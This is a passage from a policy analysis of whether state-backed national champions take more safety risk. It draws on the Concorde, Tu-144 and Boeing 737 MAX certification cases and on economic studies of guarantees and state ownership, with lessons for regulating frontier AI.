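The argument that prestige deadlines raise risk combines these incentives. Only one programme can be first, so a rival's progress sets the deadline. Officials are tempted to postpone tests that would delay the programme past that date until after it has succeeded. If the officials who could object also answer to the government that wants the success, they may object late or not at all. The state also covers part of the loss, which gives the manufacturer less reason to resist. The Tu-144 fits most of this account, but the Comet fits it less well because its manufacturer tested more than the rules required and was misled by the results.

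Concorde's defenders can reply that state money also lets a project finish its tests. In 1962 the two governments expected to spend about £70 million developing it, and the eventual cost was well over £1 billion. A private firm would probably have gone bankrupt, abandoned the plane or sold it before the tests were complete. Economists call a firm's expectation that the state will cover its losses a soft budget constraint, and they usually treat it as a cause of waste. Concorde was wasteful, with only fourteen aircraft entering airline service, but the open-ended funding kept the tests going. The Ministry of Supply had pointed to a similar benefit in 1957, when nearly every British engine in civil use had flown in military aircraft first, so the defence budget had paid to prove it safe.

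The Soviet government also paid for the Tu-144, so state money alone does not explain Concorde's caution. Concorde's manufacturers hoped to sell to foreign airlines, which could refuse a plane they did not trust, while the Tu-144 had one captive customer. Concorde also had no close rival in its last years of testing, which supports the race models' prediction that a developer with a large lead is more careful. It is little evidence of what a patient government would do with a competitor a month behind.

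Long testing did not remove the risk either. In July 2000 a Concorde ran over a strip of metal on a Paris runway, a tyre burst, and debris ruptured a fuel tank. The crash killed 113 people. Burst tyres had damaged Concordes several times before, including in 1979, when debris pierced a tank.

These three cases show that a prestige deadline can lead officials to accept a known danger, though the best example rests on a weak source. They can't show how often this happens, because the Comet and the Tu-144 are well known partly for their crashes. France's Caravelle, built by a state-owned manufacturer, had no comparable disaster. Private rivalry can produce the same failures. McDonnell Douglas developed the DC-10 in a race with Lockheed and left a known weakness in the cargo door. In 1974 the door blew out on a flight near Paris, and the crash killed 346 people.

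A mistake in frontier AI could also be harder for a government to undo than one in these aircraft. Britain grounded every Comet by withdrawing its certificate, and investigators found the cause within months by raising the wreckage and repeating the failure in a water tank. Nobody can recall an AI model that the public has already downloaded, although a developer can switch off one that runs only on its own computers.

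## Certifying aircraft when the maker is a national champion

When the Comet flew, de Havilland's inspectors checked most of its construction. Aviation regulators now rely on manufacturers for much more, including many of the judgements about whether a design is safe. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019. The investigations produced an unusually full public record of how this reliance works when the manufacturer is a firm its government can't easily do without.

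### How an aircraft earns its type certificate

Airlines cannot carry passengers in a new aircraft design until a regulator has issued a type certificate for it. In the United States, the FAA's certification process has five steps.

1. The maker applies, and the FAA lists the safety rules that the design must meet. If the design has a feature that the rules never foresaw, the FAA writes special conditions for it.
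2. The maker proposes how it will prove that it meets each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test, simulator or flight. The FAA decides which proofs it will judge itself and which it will leave to the maker's staff.
3. The maker does the work. It has to show, for example, that the wings survive one and a half times the highest load they should meet in service. It also works out what happens when each system fails. The worse the consequences, the rarer the failure must be, and a failure that could destroy the aircraft should happen less than once in a billion flight hours.
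4. The FAA reviews the results and clears the aircraft for official test flights. A separate FAA board decides how much new training airline pilots will need.
5. The FAA issues the type certificate. Each aircraft that then leaves the factory needs a certificate of its own, which confirms that it matches the approved design.

A new version of an old aircraft goes through a shorter certification process. The maker amends the existing certificate, and in general only the parts that change significantly have to meet the latest rules. The 737 MAX was the twelfth new version of an aircraft that the FAA first approved in 1967. The maker can also ask for exceptions to the rules. Most airliners certified since 1982 have a central display that ranks warnings by urgency, but the FAA let Boeing leave it off the MAX after Boeing argued that it would be impractical and expensive.

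In delegated certification, the FAA leaves some of the work to the aircraft maker's staff. Some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives during the MAX programme, judge compliance on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. The FAA has delegated work for more than fifty years because it has too few engineers to do everything and the maker's engineers know the product best. It is supposed to assess new and safety-critical features itself.

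The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the main official account of the case, says that makers' staff often do more than 90% of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its judgements are harsh, but it draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews.

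A type certificate takes effect only in the country that issued it. Before airlines elsewhere can register the aircraft, their own regulator has to validate the certificate, which means accepting it after a review. Countries sign agreements to trust one another's work, so the validating regulator usually concentrates on unusual features and on rules that differ from its own instead of repeating every test. This avoids a lot of duplicated work, but it can also spread a mistake. Regulators around the world accepted the 737 MAX largely because the FAA had approved it.

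### Why Boeing built the 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines, and promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. European launch aid had helped pay for the original A320. In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that he saw no compelling business case for putting new engines on the 737, and that an all-new plane was probably the right answer.

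That spring, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, told Boeing's chief executive that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. By August 2011 Boeing had announced the re-engined 737. One analyst put the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design. Managers later kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to the programme's milestones.

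Airlines save money if their pilots can move to a new model without simulator training, so Boeing made this a design objective for the MAX. It also agreed by contract to cut the price of every MAX delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause put between $200 million and nearly $400 million at stake. Boeing advertised in July 2014 that pilots would not need simulator training, two years before the FAA decided.

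The new engines were larger, so Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward on the wings, which changed how the aircraft handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s. MCAS pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

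The House committee traced what people inside Boeing knew about MCAS and what reached the FAA.

| | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activates wrongly, and calls the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that Boeing passed this on. FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds |
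| June 2013 | Staff decide to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training. An authorised representative agrees | The committee found no evidence that the representative told the FAA |
| March 2016 | Managers approve a more powerful MCAS that also works at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The FAA agrees. The officials responsible learn of the redesign only after the first crash |
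| June 2016 | After a test flight, an authorised representative raises concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation. Colleagues discount them | The representative does not tell the FAA |

Boeing did not repeat its failure analyses after making MCAS more powerful. The chief engineer who approved the change told the committee that he hadn't known that MCAS depended on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond.

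### Two crashes and the order of the groundings

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX with a faulty sensor took off from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches would cut it off, but the crew's log entry did not mention this. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false reading set off MCAS four times, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the total deaths to 346.

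FAA staff had calculated in December 2018 that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, with over 2,900 deaths. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. This was less reckless than it sounds, because 15 crashes over several decades come to fewer than one a year, and the FAA expected the fix within months. But the estimate was far too low, since the second crash came three months later.

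China ordered its airlines to stop flying the MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash. The European Union followed on March 12, Canada on the morning of March 13, and the FAA that afternoon. China and Europe each had a home manufacturer that stood to gain from Boeing's trouble, so their speed might reflect rivalry as well as caution. Canada is a better comparison because it no longer had a large airliner champion of its own. It acted on satellite data that showed how alike the two crashed flights had been, and the FAA gave similar reasons.

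Boeing changed the software, and the FAA allowed the MAX back into service in November 2020. The FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues it had to resolve. European regulators did their own test flights and took two months longer. Chinese airlines did not fly passengers in the MAX again until January 2023.

### Closeness, shareholders or too few staff

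The American government depended on Boeing, although it did not own the company and government money had little to do with MCAS. Boeing was a major military supplier and one of the country's largest exporters, it had no American rival in large airliners, and the FAA needed its engineers to certify its planes. If such dependence leads a state to shield a champion from scrutiny, there should be some sign of it in the MAX case.

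The House committee called the FAA's failure "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve the firm it regulated. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft internal survey, 56% of the staff in the FAA's certification service said that there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it was affecting safety. But this evidence shows a general leaning towards Boeing and does not explain the approval of MCAS, because nobody had told FAA officials about the hazard.

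A staff shortage fits the MCAS approval better. In 2019 the FAA asked regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe and elsewhere to examine how it had certified the software. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX and that they had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reported that the panel also found that Boeing had not briefed regulators adequately and that the certification rules had fallen behind increasingly complex aircraft.

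Hiring more specialists might not have been enough, because the system also relied on Boeing's authorised representatives to speak up. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The panel also found evidence of such pressure. The regulator's staffing and its closeness to the company are hard to separate here, because a regulator that can borrow a champion's engineers has less reason to hire its own. After some years, it may no longer be able to tell when the borrowed engineers have left something out.

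Shareholder pressure explains Boeing's conduct better than it explains the FAA's. Between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends. The economist William Lazonick argued that this may have left too little for testing and safety analysis. Boeing did cut 2,000 hours of testing on the MAX's avionics in 2012 to save money. But a company that could spend $60 billion on its shareholders could have afforded the tests, so the problem was its priorities.

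Those priorities served shareholders badly in the end. By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crashes at about $19 billion. If only the Southwest clause had been at stake, avoiding simulator training would have made financial sense for Boeing only if it raised the chance of such a disaster by less than about two percentage points. Probably nobody at Boeing did this calculation. The people who decided on training often weren't the ones who knew about the 10-second test, and the chief engineer lacked facts he would have needed.

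Moral hazard is a weaker explanation. Boeing bore most of the $19 billion itself, and it had no promise of rescue when it designed MCAS. It may still have considered itself too important to fail. In March 2020, when the pandemic stopped most flying, Congress set aside $17 billion in loans for companies critical to national security, and most observers assumed it had Boeing in mind. Boeing instead borrowed $25 billion from private investors, who may have lent more readily because they expected the government to support the company.

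None of these explanations accounts for everything, and private competition set off the sequence. Boeing hurried because it was about to lose an American customer, and a company with no government ties might have done the same. Boeing's government ties may instead explain why the outside check was so weak.

None of the explanations fits one finding well. In February 2019, between the two crashes, a draft FAA review concluded that Boeing had complied with the rules when it certified the MAX. Those rules did not require Boeing to tell the FAA about the 10-second test, so even an independent and well-staffed regulator might have approved the plane.

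### The 2020 law and what has happened since

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Makers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA approves each new maker's employee who will act on its behalf and can fine a maker that pressures them. It may not delegate decisions about critical systems until it has checked the maker's assumptions about how pilots will react. These provisions deal fairly directly with what went wrong with MCAS.

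The law also barred the FAA from certifying, after December 2022, any airliner without the kind of central warning display that it had let Boeing leave off the MAX. Boeing had two more versions of the MAX awaiting approval, and its chief executive said publicly that it might cancel one of them. Congress then exempted both in return for some smaller safety improvements. Pilots' unions disagreed about whether a MAX fleet with two different cockpits would be safer, so the exemption was defensible on safety grounds. It is still the clearest case of protection in the story, because Congress had written the rule in response to the MAX and waived it when the champion's product line was at risk.

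In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back the bolts that held it. Nobody died, but the FAA responded more firmly than it had in 2018. It grounded the affected aircraft the next day and then capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 a month. A month later, an expert panel created by the 2020 law reported that Boeing's senior managers and its other employees had very different views of the company's safety culture.

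By the start of 2026, Boeing had regained some of its freedom. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority to use its own staff in certification for three more years. In September it let Boeing sign off some newly built MAXs and 787s again, alternating weeks with government inspectors, and in October it raised the limit on MAX production to 42 a month. The Justice Department, which had accused Boeing of conspiring to defraud the FAA over MCAS, dropped the criminal case in 2025 in exchange for about $1.1 billion in payments and safety spending. The judge who dismissed the case doubted that dismissal served the public interest but held that he could not refuse it.

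### China's C919 and the foreign check

Regulators abroad might catch what a regulator too close to its own country's champion misses. The C919, Comac's rival to the 737 and the A320, is a good test of this because the Chinese state both owns Comac and runs the regulator that certified the plane in September 2022. The approval wasn't hasty, since the C919 had been in testing for more than five years after its first flight in May 2017, compared with about 13 months for the 737 MAX. Some of the difference reflects Comac's inexperience and the C919 being a new design.

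The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which also certifies Airbus planes, has tested the C919 itself rather than rely on the Chinese certificate. Chen (2026) reported in *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet* that EASA pilots had spent months flying the jet in China, deliberately putting it into stalls and spins. Two people with knowledge of the tests said in July 2026 that the flights were nearly finished and had found no major hardware risks. Test flights are part of the third of EASA's four certification steps, and the same people cautioned that approval was not imminent. In November, *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026) still described approval as a multi-year process.

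European approval matters mostly because customers want it. Chen (2026), in *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred*, cites an executive of the airline's parent company who said that Western certification would improve the C919's chances. Inside China, airlines had flown the jet for three years without Western certification, and Comac had delivered 37. Some foreign markets also accept Comac's jets. Wu reports that airlines in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam fly nine of its smaller C909s, and that Chinese airlines fly the C919 to Mongolia. Foreign certification therefore restrains a champion only to the extent that the champion wants to sell in places whose regulators require it.

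Governments can also bargain over approvals. Noude (2026), in *Le C919 contre l'A320*, cites a Bloomberg report that China's regulator had for months held up paperwork that Airbus jets need to enter service there, apparently to press EASA over the C919. Deliveries had recovered by May, according to *Airbus kann im Mai viele Flugzeuge nach China liefern* (2026), a German trade report that cites Reuters. Tang (2026) argued in *EU isn’t just selling aircraft to China. It’s helping strengthen a competitor* that China's large Airbus orders also give Beijing leverage. EASA had not certified the C919 by late November.

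EASA's slowness is difficult to interpret, because a careful regulator would take its time over a manufacturer's first large jet, and so would one that wanted to protect Airbus. The reported test results are some evidence against protectionism, since an agency looking for excuses to delay could have found them. But only EASA's staff know whether the remaining work is necessary. A foreign regulator is independent of the champion it examines, but it may have one of its own to protect.

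### Airliners became safer anyway

Two state-supported rivals have dominated the market for large airliners since 1997, and flying has become much safer in that time. MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague estimated that a passenger's risk of dying per boarding worldwide fell from about one in 2.7 million between 1998 and 2007 to one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, even with the MAX crashes included. In the United States, the risk is now below one in 98 million, according to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025).

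This is evidence against the claim that champions must lead to unsafe products. It is weaker evidence on whether they make products safer or more dangerous than independent firms would, because accidents also fell thanks to better pilot training, air traffic control and cockpit warnings, and a system that lets anyone in aviation report a mistake anonymously and without punishment. An average can also hide a bad design. Two of the first few hundred 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, while the rest of the world's fleet kept getting safer.

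In a 2020 study for the University of California, Berkeley, Will Hunt asked whether international competition was pushing aviation companies to adopt AI before they could show that it was safe. He found little sign of a race to the bottom. Gupta (2020), summarising the study for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes a "gentle race to the top". The industry was trying AI first in tasks such as predicting maintenance and planning routes, where an error is unlikely to cause a crash. Hunt thought this was a good way to develop standards before using AI in flight control.

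Hunt's finding is reassuring about aviation, but aircraft makers already needed type certificates. A manufacturer that wants a neural network to control an aircraft must first persuade a regulator that it meets the existing rules, so it gains little by rushing. Frontier AI developers have mostly faced no such requirement. The study therefore seems to be better evidence that strong approval rules can contain a race than that rivals will be careful without them. It also predates most of today's state backing for AI developers.

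### How aircraft differ from AI

Airlines want safe aircraft because a crash kills their crews and passengers, destroys an expensive plane and frightens customers away. Airlines that grounded their MAXs also claimed compensation from Boeing. An AI developer's customers have less reason to insist on safety, because much of the harm could fall on other people.

Plane crashes are also easy to see and usually possible to trace. Investigators can examine the flight recorders and wreckage, and they publish what they find. Regulators connected the Ethiopian crash with the Lion Air one in three days. Harm from AI can be spread over thousands of people who each lose a little, and a fraud victim may never learn that the fraudster used a model, let alone which one. A regulator could excuse a champion much more easily with AI, because nobody else would have the evidence to contradict it. Serious AI accidents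 may also come with fewer small warnings than aviation's reporting system collects.

Aviation has had decades to work out its test methods. Engineers know roughly how a wing bends, and a test to one and a half times the expected load means the same thing to every regulator. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), the critical systems specialists Bloomfield and Rushby compare this tradition with AI developers' safety frameworks. They worry that the methods for AI lack theories that would let anyone be confident of how a system will behave. Governments have begun to test AI models, but saying that a model passed is a weaker claim than certifying a wing. Weak methods leave more to officials' judgement, which is where pressure from a national champion can have the most effect.

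These problems are worse for frontier AI because certification is slow and models change quickly. Boeing applied for the MAX's certificate in January 2012 and received it more than five years later, for a fixed design. Frontier developers release new models every few months and often change them after release. A foreign regulator would also struggle to act as EASA has with the C919. A country can refuse to register an aircraft, but it would find it harder to block a model that people can use online or download.

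Most of these differences suggest that approval of a national champion's AI would be weaker than approval of its aircraft, but one suggests the opposite, at least for now. The FAA had only one American maker of large airliners to regulate, so it could not compare Boeing with a domestic competitor, and any measure severe enough to threaten Boeing also threatened the country's whole airliner industry. The United States has several frontier AI developers, so a regulator there can compare their tests, hire people who have worked at more than one of them, and hold back one developer's model without leaving the country dependent on foreign ones. The government would lose that advantage if it merged the developers into one champion or let all but one fail.

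## Statistical studies: do state-backed firms take more risk?

The 737 MAX investigations covered one company, while statistical studies compare hundreds, some with state backing and some without. Most measure financial risk, such as how likely a bank's borrowers are to default or how much a firm's profits vary from year to year. A few measure physical safety by counting pollution violations, deaths at work or incidents at nuclear plants. A firm can be financially cautious and still careless about safety, so the two kinds of evidence should be considered separately.

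### Firms that the state will not let fail

An ordinary firm that loses money for long enough has to close. The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that this did not hold in socialist economies, and he coined the term "soft budget constraint" for the expectation of state support, which Concorde's makers also had. In a tribute quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), the economist Gérard Roland explains that loss-making state enterprises never shut down, so their managers paid little attention to prices and kept asking for more supplies, which led to shortages across the economy.

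Firms in market economies can have soft budgets too. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) compares soft budgets with other commitment problems, in which someone wants to make a promise but will later have good reason to break it.

Suppose a government lends a firm €100 million for a factory, and the project goes badly. Another €40 million would finish the factory, which would then be worth €60 million to the government, counting the jobs. The first €100 million is already lost, so the government gains by paying the extra €40 million, but it ends up spending €140 million on something worth €60 million. It would have done better to convince the firm at the start that no more money would come, because the firm might then have dropped a doubtful project. But the firm can predict that the government will pay to finish the factory.

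An implicit guarantee is a widely held but unwritten expectation that the state will rescue a firm. It differs from a soft budget constraint mainly in that lenders, as well as the firm's managers, expect the rescue. Because they expect to be repaid whatever the firm does, lenders charge it less interest and watch it less closely.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies, are the best-known example. Congress chartered both to support home lending, but private shareholders owned them. They bought mortgages from banks, promised to cover any defaults, and sold the mortgages on to investors. Their securities carried a statement that the US government did not guarantee them, but investors mostly ignored it and lent to the companies at rates only a little above the government's own. This made the business very profitable for shareholders and executives. At the end of 2007 the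 two companies' capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, came to less than 2% of the mortgages they owned or guaranteed. After house prices fell, the government took control of both companies in September 2008 and eventually put in about $190 billion. Lenders got their money back, while the shareholders lost nearly everything and both chief executives lost their jobs.

The lenders were right to disbelieve the written denial, which is a reason to give little weight to official statements in 2025 that AI companies would get no federal backstop. It is less clear how far the guarantee caused the bad lending, because Wall Street banks that had no such charter bundled mortgages that defaulted much more often. The guarantee's most direct effect was to let the companies run on so little capital, since ordinary lenders would have demanded more. Shareholders faced ruin if things went wrong, but this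 did not make the companies careful enough.

### German savings banks lose their guarantee

The effect of a state guarantee is hard to measure because governments usually grant one in a crisis, when firms are changing their behaviour anyway. Germany's local savings banks are a cleaner test. They had a state guarantee so complete that they could not legally become insolvent. Commercial banks complained that this was unfair, and in July 2001 the European Union ordered Germany to end the guarantees as illegal subsidies. No banking crisis prompted the decision, and local governments still owned the savings banks after the guarantees changed.

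Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, studied 452 of these savings banks from 1996 to 2006. The effect sizes below come from their 2012 working version, which covers 87,702 business borrowers. They calculated a Z-score for each borrower, which combines five ratios from the firm's accounts, such as profits relative to assets. A higher score means the firm is less likely to go bankrupt.

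After the guarantee ended, the average borrower's Z-score was 7.7% higher. The banks dropped some of their riskiest customers and, to a greater extent, became choosier about new ones. The average loan was 17.5% smaller. The remaining customers paid about 0.88 percentage points more interest even though they were safer, which suggests that the guarantee had subsidized their loans. An earlier version of *The impact of public guarantees on bank risk taking* has nearly the same figures for Z-scores and loan sizes but puts the rise in interest at 0.46 points, so the interest estimate is less certain.

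A recession hit Germany in 2002 and might have made all banks more cautious, so Gropp and colleagues compared the savings banks with 877 other German banks that had never had the guarantee.

| | Savings banks, before | Savings banks, after | Other banks, before | Other banks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility of return on assets, % | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Distance from insolvency (higher is safer) | 3.18 | 3.68 | 4.26 | 3.62 |
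| Interest on bonds above the safe rate, % | 0.45 | 0.51 | 1.08 | 1.06 |

The first two rows compare the six years before the decision with the six years after, and the last compares the twelve weeks on either side of it. Savings banks were riskier than the other banks before the decision and about as safe afterward. Those that had lent to the weakest borrowers under the guarantee changed the most. The change in bond interest is small, perhaps because the old guarantee still covered bonds the banks had already issued. Savings banks also relied less on lenders who would lose money if the bank failed, and more on insured deposits.

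This is good evidence of moral hazard, but the comparison probably overstates the effect. Some borrowers whom the savings banks turned away presumably went to the other banks, which would make those banks riskier and widen the gap. The rise in Z-scores alone is moderate.

In theory, a guarantee can also make a bank more cautious, because it lowers borrowing costs and so raises the future profits the bank would lose if it failed. Gropp and colleagues call the value of those profits the bank's charter value. Among the small savings banks, moral hazard outweighed this effect. Germany's large regional state banks, the Landesbanken, lost their guarantee in the same ruling. According to a study that Christa Hainz of the ifo Institute presented at ZEW, a German research institute, this lowered their credit ratings and charter value. Theory suggests that banks in this position may take bigger risks,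 and the Landesbanken could still issue guaranteed bonds until 2005.

A government would find it harder to withdraw a guarantee from a frontier developer than from a savings bank. The savings banks had about €1.8 billion of assets on average, and Gropp and colleagues chose them partly because a government could plausibly let one fail. If a government promised to stop protecting its only AI champion, lenders might reasonably expect it to change its mind.

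The savings banks' results apply most directly to how an AI developer spends borrowed money. A company whose lenders expect a rescue can borrow cheaply to build data centres that pay off only if demand grows very fast. This financial risk becomes a safety problem indirectly, for example if a heavily indebted developer releases a model early because it needs the revenue. The effect should be weaker for a developer that raises most of its money from shareholders, because it relies less on lenders.

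### Why state owners can be cautious

Studies of ownership seem to contradict the bank results. *The role of state and foreign owners in corporate risk-taking* (Boubakri, Cosset and Saffar, 2013) examined 381 firms in 57 countries after their governments had sold part or all of them. Firms in which the state kept a larger stake took less risk, and firms with more foreign ownership took more.

Boubakri, Cosset and Saffar's 2011 working version, *Corporate Risk-Taking in Privatized Firms*, uses a smaller sample of 190 nonfinancial firms from 36 countries. It measures risk-taking by how much each firm's return on assets varied over four-year periods. If the state's share rose from 13% to 65%, with everything else at its average, this volatility fell from 0.041 to 0.026, more than a third. It fell by about as much when a firm had a politician or former politician on its board. When foreign owners'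 share rose from 10% to 29%, volatility rose from 0.031 to 0.038.

Guarantees and state ownership can have opposite effects on risk-taking because they change the incentives of different people. Suppose a firm can choose a steady project that earns $100 million or a gamble that earns $300 million half the time and loses $200 million the other half. The gamble earns $50 million on average, so private owners who bear the losses choose the steady project. If the state promises to cover the losses, the gamble is worth $150 million on average to the owners, and they take it. An official running the firm for the state would probably choose the steady project, since the official gets no share of the $300 million but could be fired for losing $200 million.

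Boubakri and colleagues similarly argue that politicians want stable employment and re-election more than high profits, and that the managers they appoint may be better at dealing with politicians than with competitors. The effect was stronger in countries where governments are more likely to seize firms' profits, which gives managers less reason to pursue them.

Steady profits are only a rough sign of caution. A firm with a protected market has steady profits however it behaves, and 28% of the firms in the 2011 sample were utilities. Governments may also have kept the steadier firms and sold the others faster, although Boubakri and colleagues report that their result held up in tests for this kind of reverse causation. Most importantly, volatility is a very poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. A firm that saves money every year by skipping safety tests can have smooth profits until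 an accident happens.

In *Post-Privatization State Ownership and Bank Risk-Taking*, Boubakri, El Ghoul and colleagues (2019) found that among privatised banks in 45 countries, those with more state ownership took more risk. They attribute this to political goals and soft budget constraints. The pattern was stronger during the global financial crisis and in countries with many state enterprises, and good regulation weakened it. This fits the German evidence that savings banks took more risk while they had the guarantee, even though they had government owners throughout.

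One possible explanation for both results is that officials prefer whatever is least likely to get them blamed. At a manufacturer, that may be a cautious investment plan. At a bank, it may be a financially risky loan to a struggling local employer, because refusing it would lead to job losses this year, while a default would come later.

If this is right, a government that owned part of an AI developer might make it more cautious or less. Officials would want more testing if they feared blame for an accident, and an earlier release if they feared blame for falling behind a foreign rival. A lead is much easier to see than an accident that didn't happen. The size of the stake would also matter. The ownership studies compare small stakes with majority control, and a government with a few percent of an AI developer would have much less say over its plans than a majority owner, though lenders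 might still expect it to rescue the company.

Shareholders don't seem to find state ownership reassuring. *The political determinants of the cost of equity* (Bennasr, Boubakri and Cosset, 2012) studied 236 firms in 38 countries that governments had privatised between 1987 and 2006. The larger the government's stake, the higher the return that investors demanded on the firm's shares, perhaps because they worried that officials would use the firm for their own purposes. Lenders may still charge state-backed firms less, because a rescue usually saves lenders first.

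### Public polluters and their regulators

None of these studies counts accidents or injuries. Research on physical safety covers issues more like those at the FAA, namely whether firms close to the state follow the rules and whether regulators punish them when they don't.

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) uses American environmental law to study this question, because the same rules cover public and private facilities that do much the same work. It compares public and private facilities among 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and among 4,277 large water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. The estimates control for differences between states and years, the facility's past violations and county wealth, among other things.

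| | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals breaking clean air rules | 9% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals with serious or persistent violations | 20% more likely |
| Water utilities' health violations | 14% more |
| Water utilities' failures to test, report or inform the public | 29% more |
| Fines for power plants and hospitals that broke the rules | about 20% less likely |

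Most violations are rare, so the absolute gaps are small. Public power plants and hospitals were about one percentage point more likely than private ones to break the rules in a given year. The evidence on enforcement is also weaker than the evidence on violations. Regulators were about as likely to take some action against public facilities as against private ones, and only fines clearly differed. Public water utilities that broke the rules seemed slightly less likely to face formal action, but this could be chance. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large polluter, not just power plants and hospitals, the gap in compliance was no longer statistically significant.

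They explain the pattern by how compliance and punishment affect public agencies and private firms. A private firm can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a public agency has to persuade politicians to raise charges. A fine on a public agency takes money from the public that the regulator serves, and the regulator can hardly shut down a city's only water supply. Public agencies also have political allies. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of disputes with regulators and in court over its Tellico Dam, Congress exempted the dam from the law. Congress did much the same for Boeing when it waived the cockpit warning rule for the last versions of the MAX.

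Only part of this carries over to a national champion in AI. Waterworks break rules partly because they are short of money and cannot easily raise prices, whereas a champion with state funding could afford to comply. The difficulty of enforcement seems more likely to carry over. As with the FAA and Boeing, a regulator could hardly threaten to close a country's only developer, and the state would bear part of any fine on a firm it partly owns.

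The largest gap is in failures to test and report, which is also the gap most relevant to AI. Konisky and Teodoro think these failures reflect management more than the health violations do, since a utility can exceed a contaminant limit just because its river is dirty. A developer that skips a safety evaluation or reports it late has made a similar management choice. According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky suggested that stronger incentives and more help with compliance could be alternatives to selling public facilities.

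### Political connections and worker deaths in China

A firm can have the state's protection without being state-owned. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) studied 276 publicly listed Chinese companies in dangerous industries such as coal, chemicals, metals and construction. They counted a firm as politically connected if one of its top executives had been a mayor or vice-mayor of the city where it was based, or had held a post of at least equal rank in provincial or central government. Between 2008 and 2013, the companies recorded 1,332 deaths at work. Connected firms had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.024 at other firms.

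Connected firms were also larger and had more state ownership, so the raw gap of more than three to one could have other causes. Fisman and Wang controlled for size, industry, province and state ownership, and the death rate was still two to three times as high. They then compared firms that gained or lost a connected executive with themselves over time, and deaths were still roughly twice as frequent in the connected years. State ownership didn't consistently predict deaths once they controlled for connections.

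The most likely explanation is weak inspection. In years without a death, newspapers reported a major safety violation at 4.6% of the firms when they had no connected executive and at none when they had one. This difference is only suggestive because such violations are rare. In years with a death, the rate was about 16% with or without a connected executive. So connections seem to have kept inspectors away before a death without protecting the firm after one. Connected firms were also less likely to be fined for pollution.

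Politically connected firms were more profitable than others, but this advantage disappeared in the year after a fatal accident. Their share prices fell by more than 8% relative to unconnected firms within 30 trading days, and many of them lost their connected executive. Of 26 executives who left after fatal accidents, 19 moved to other senior jobs in business. This is moral hazard at the level of the individual manager, who gained from the risk but didn't bear much of the loss.

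The evidence is observational, and Fisman and Wang advise treating it with some caution. A company may hire a former mayor because it expects trouble with inspectors. Some firms may also hide deaths, but connected firms are better able to do so, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one.

From 2005, some Chinese provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, which blocked local officials from promotion if deaths in their area exceeded a target. Death rates then fell, mainly at connected firms, so the rules seem to have helped. However, pollution fines at these firms fell too, which may mean they began using their influence to avoid environmental rules instead. Provinces chose whether to adopt the rules, so this result is also only suggestive.

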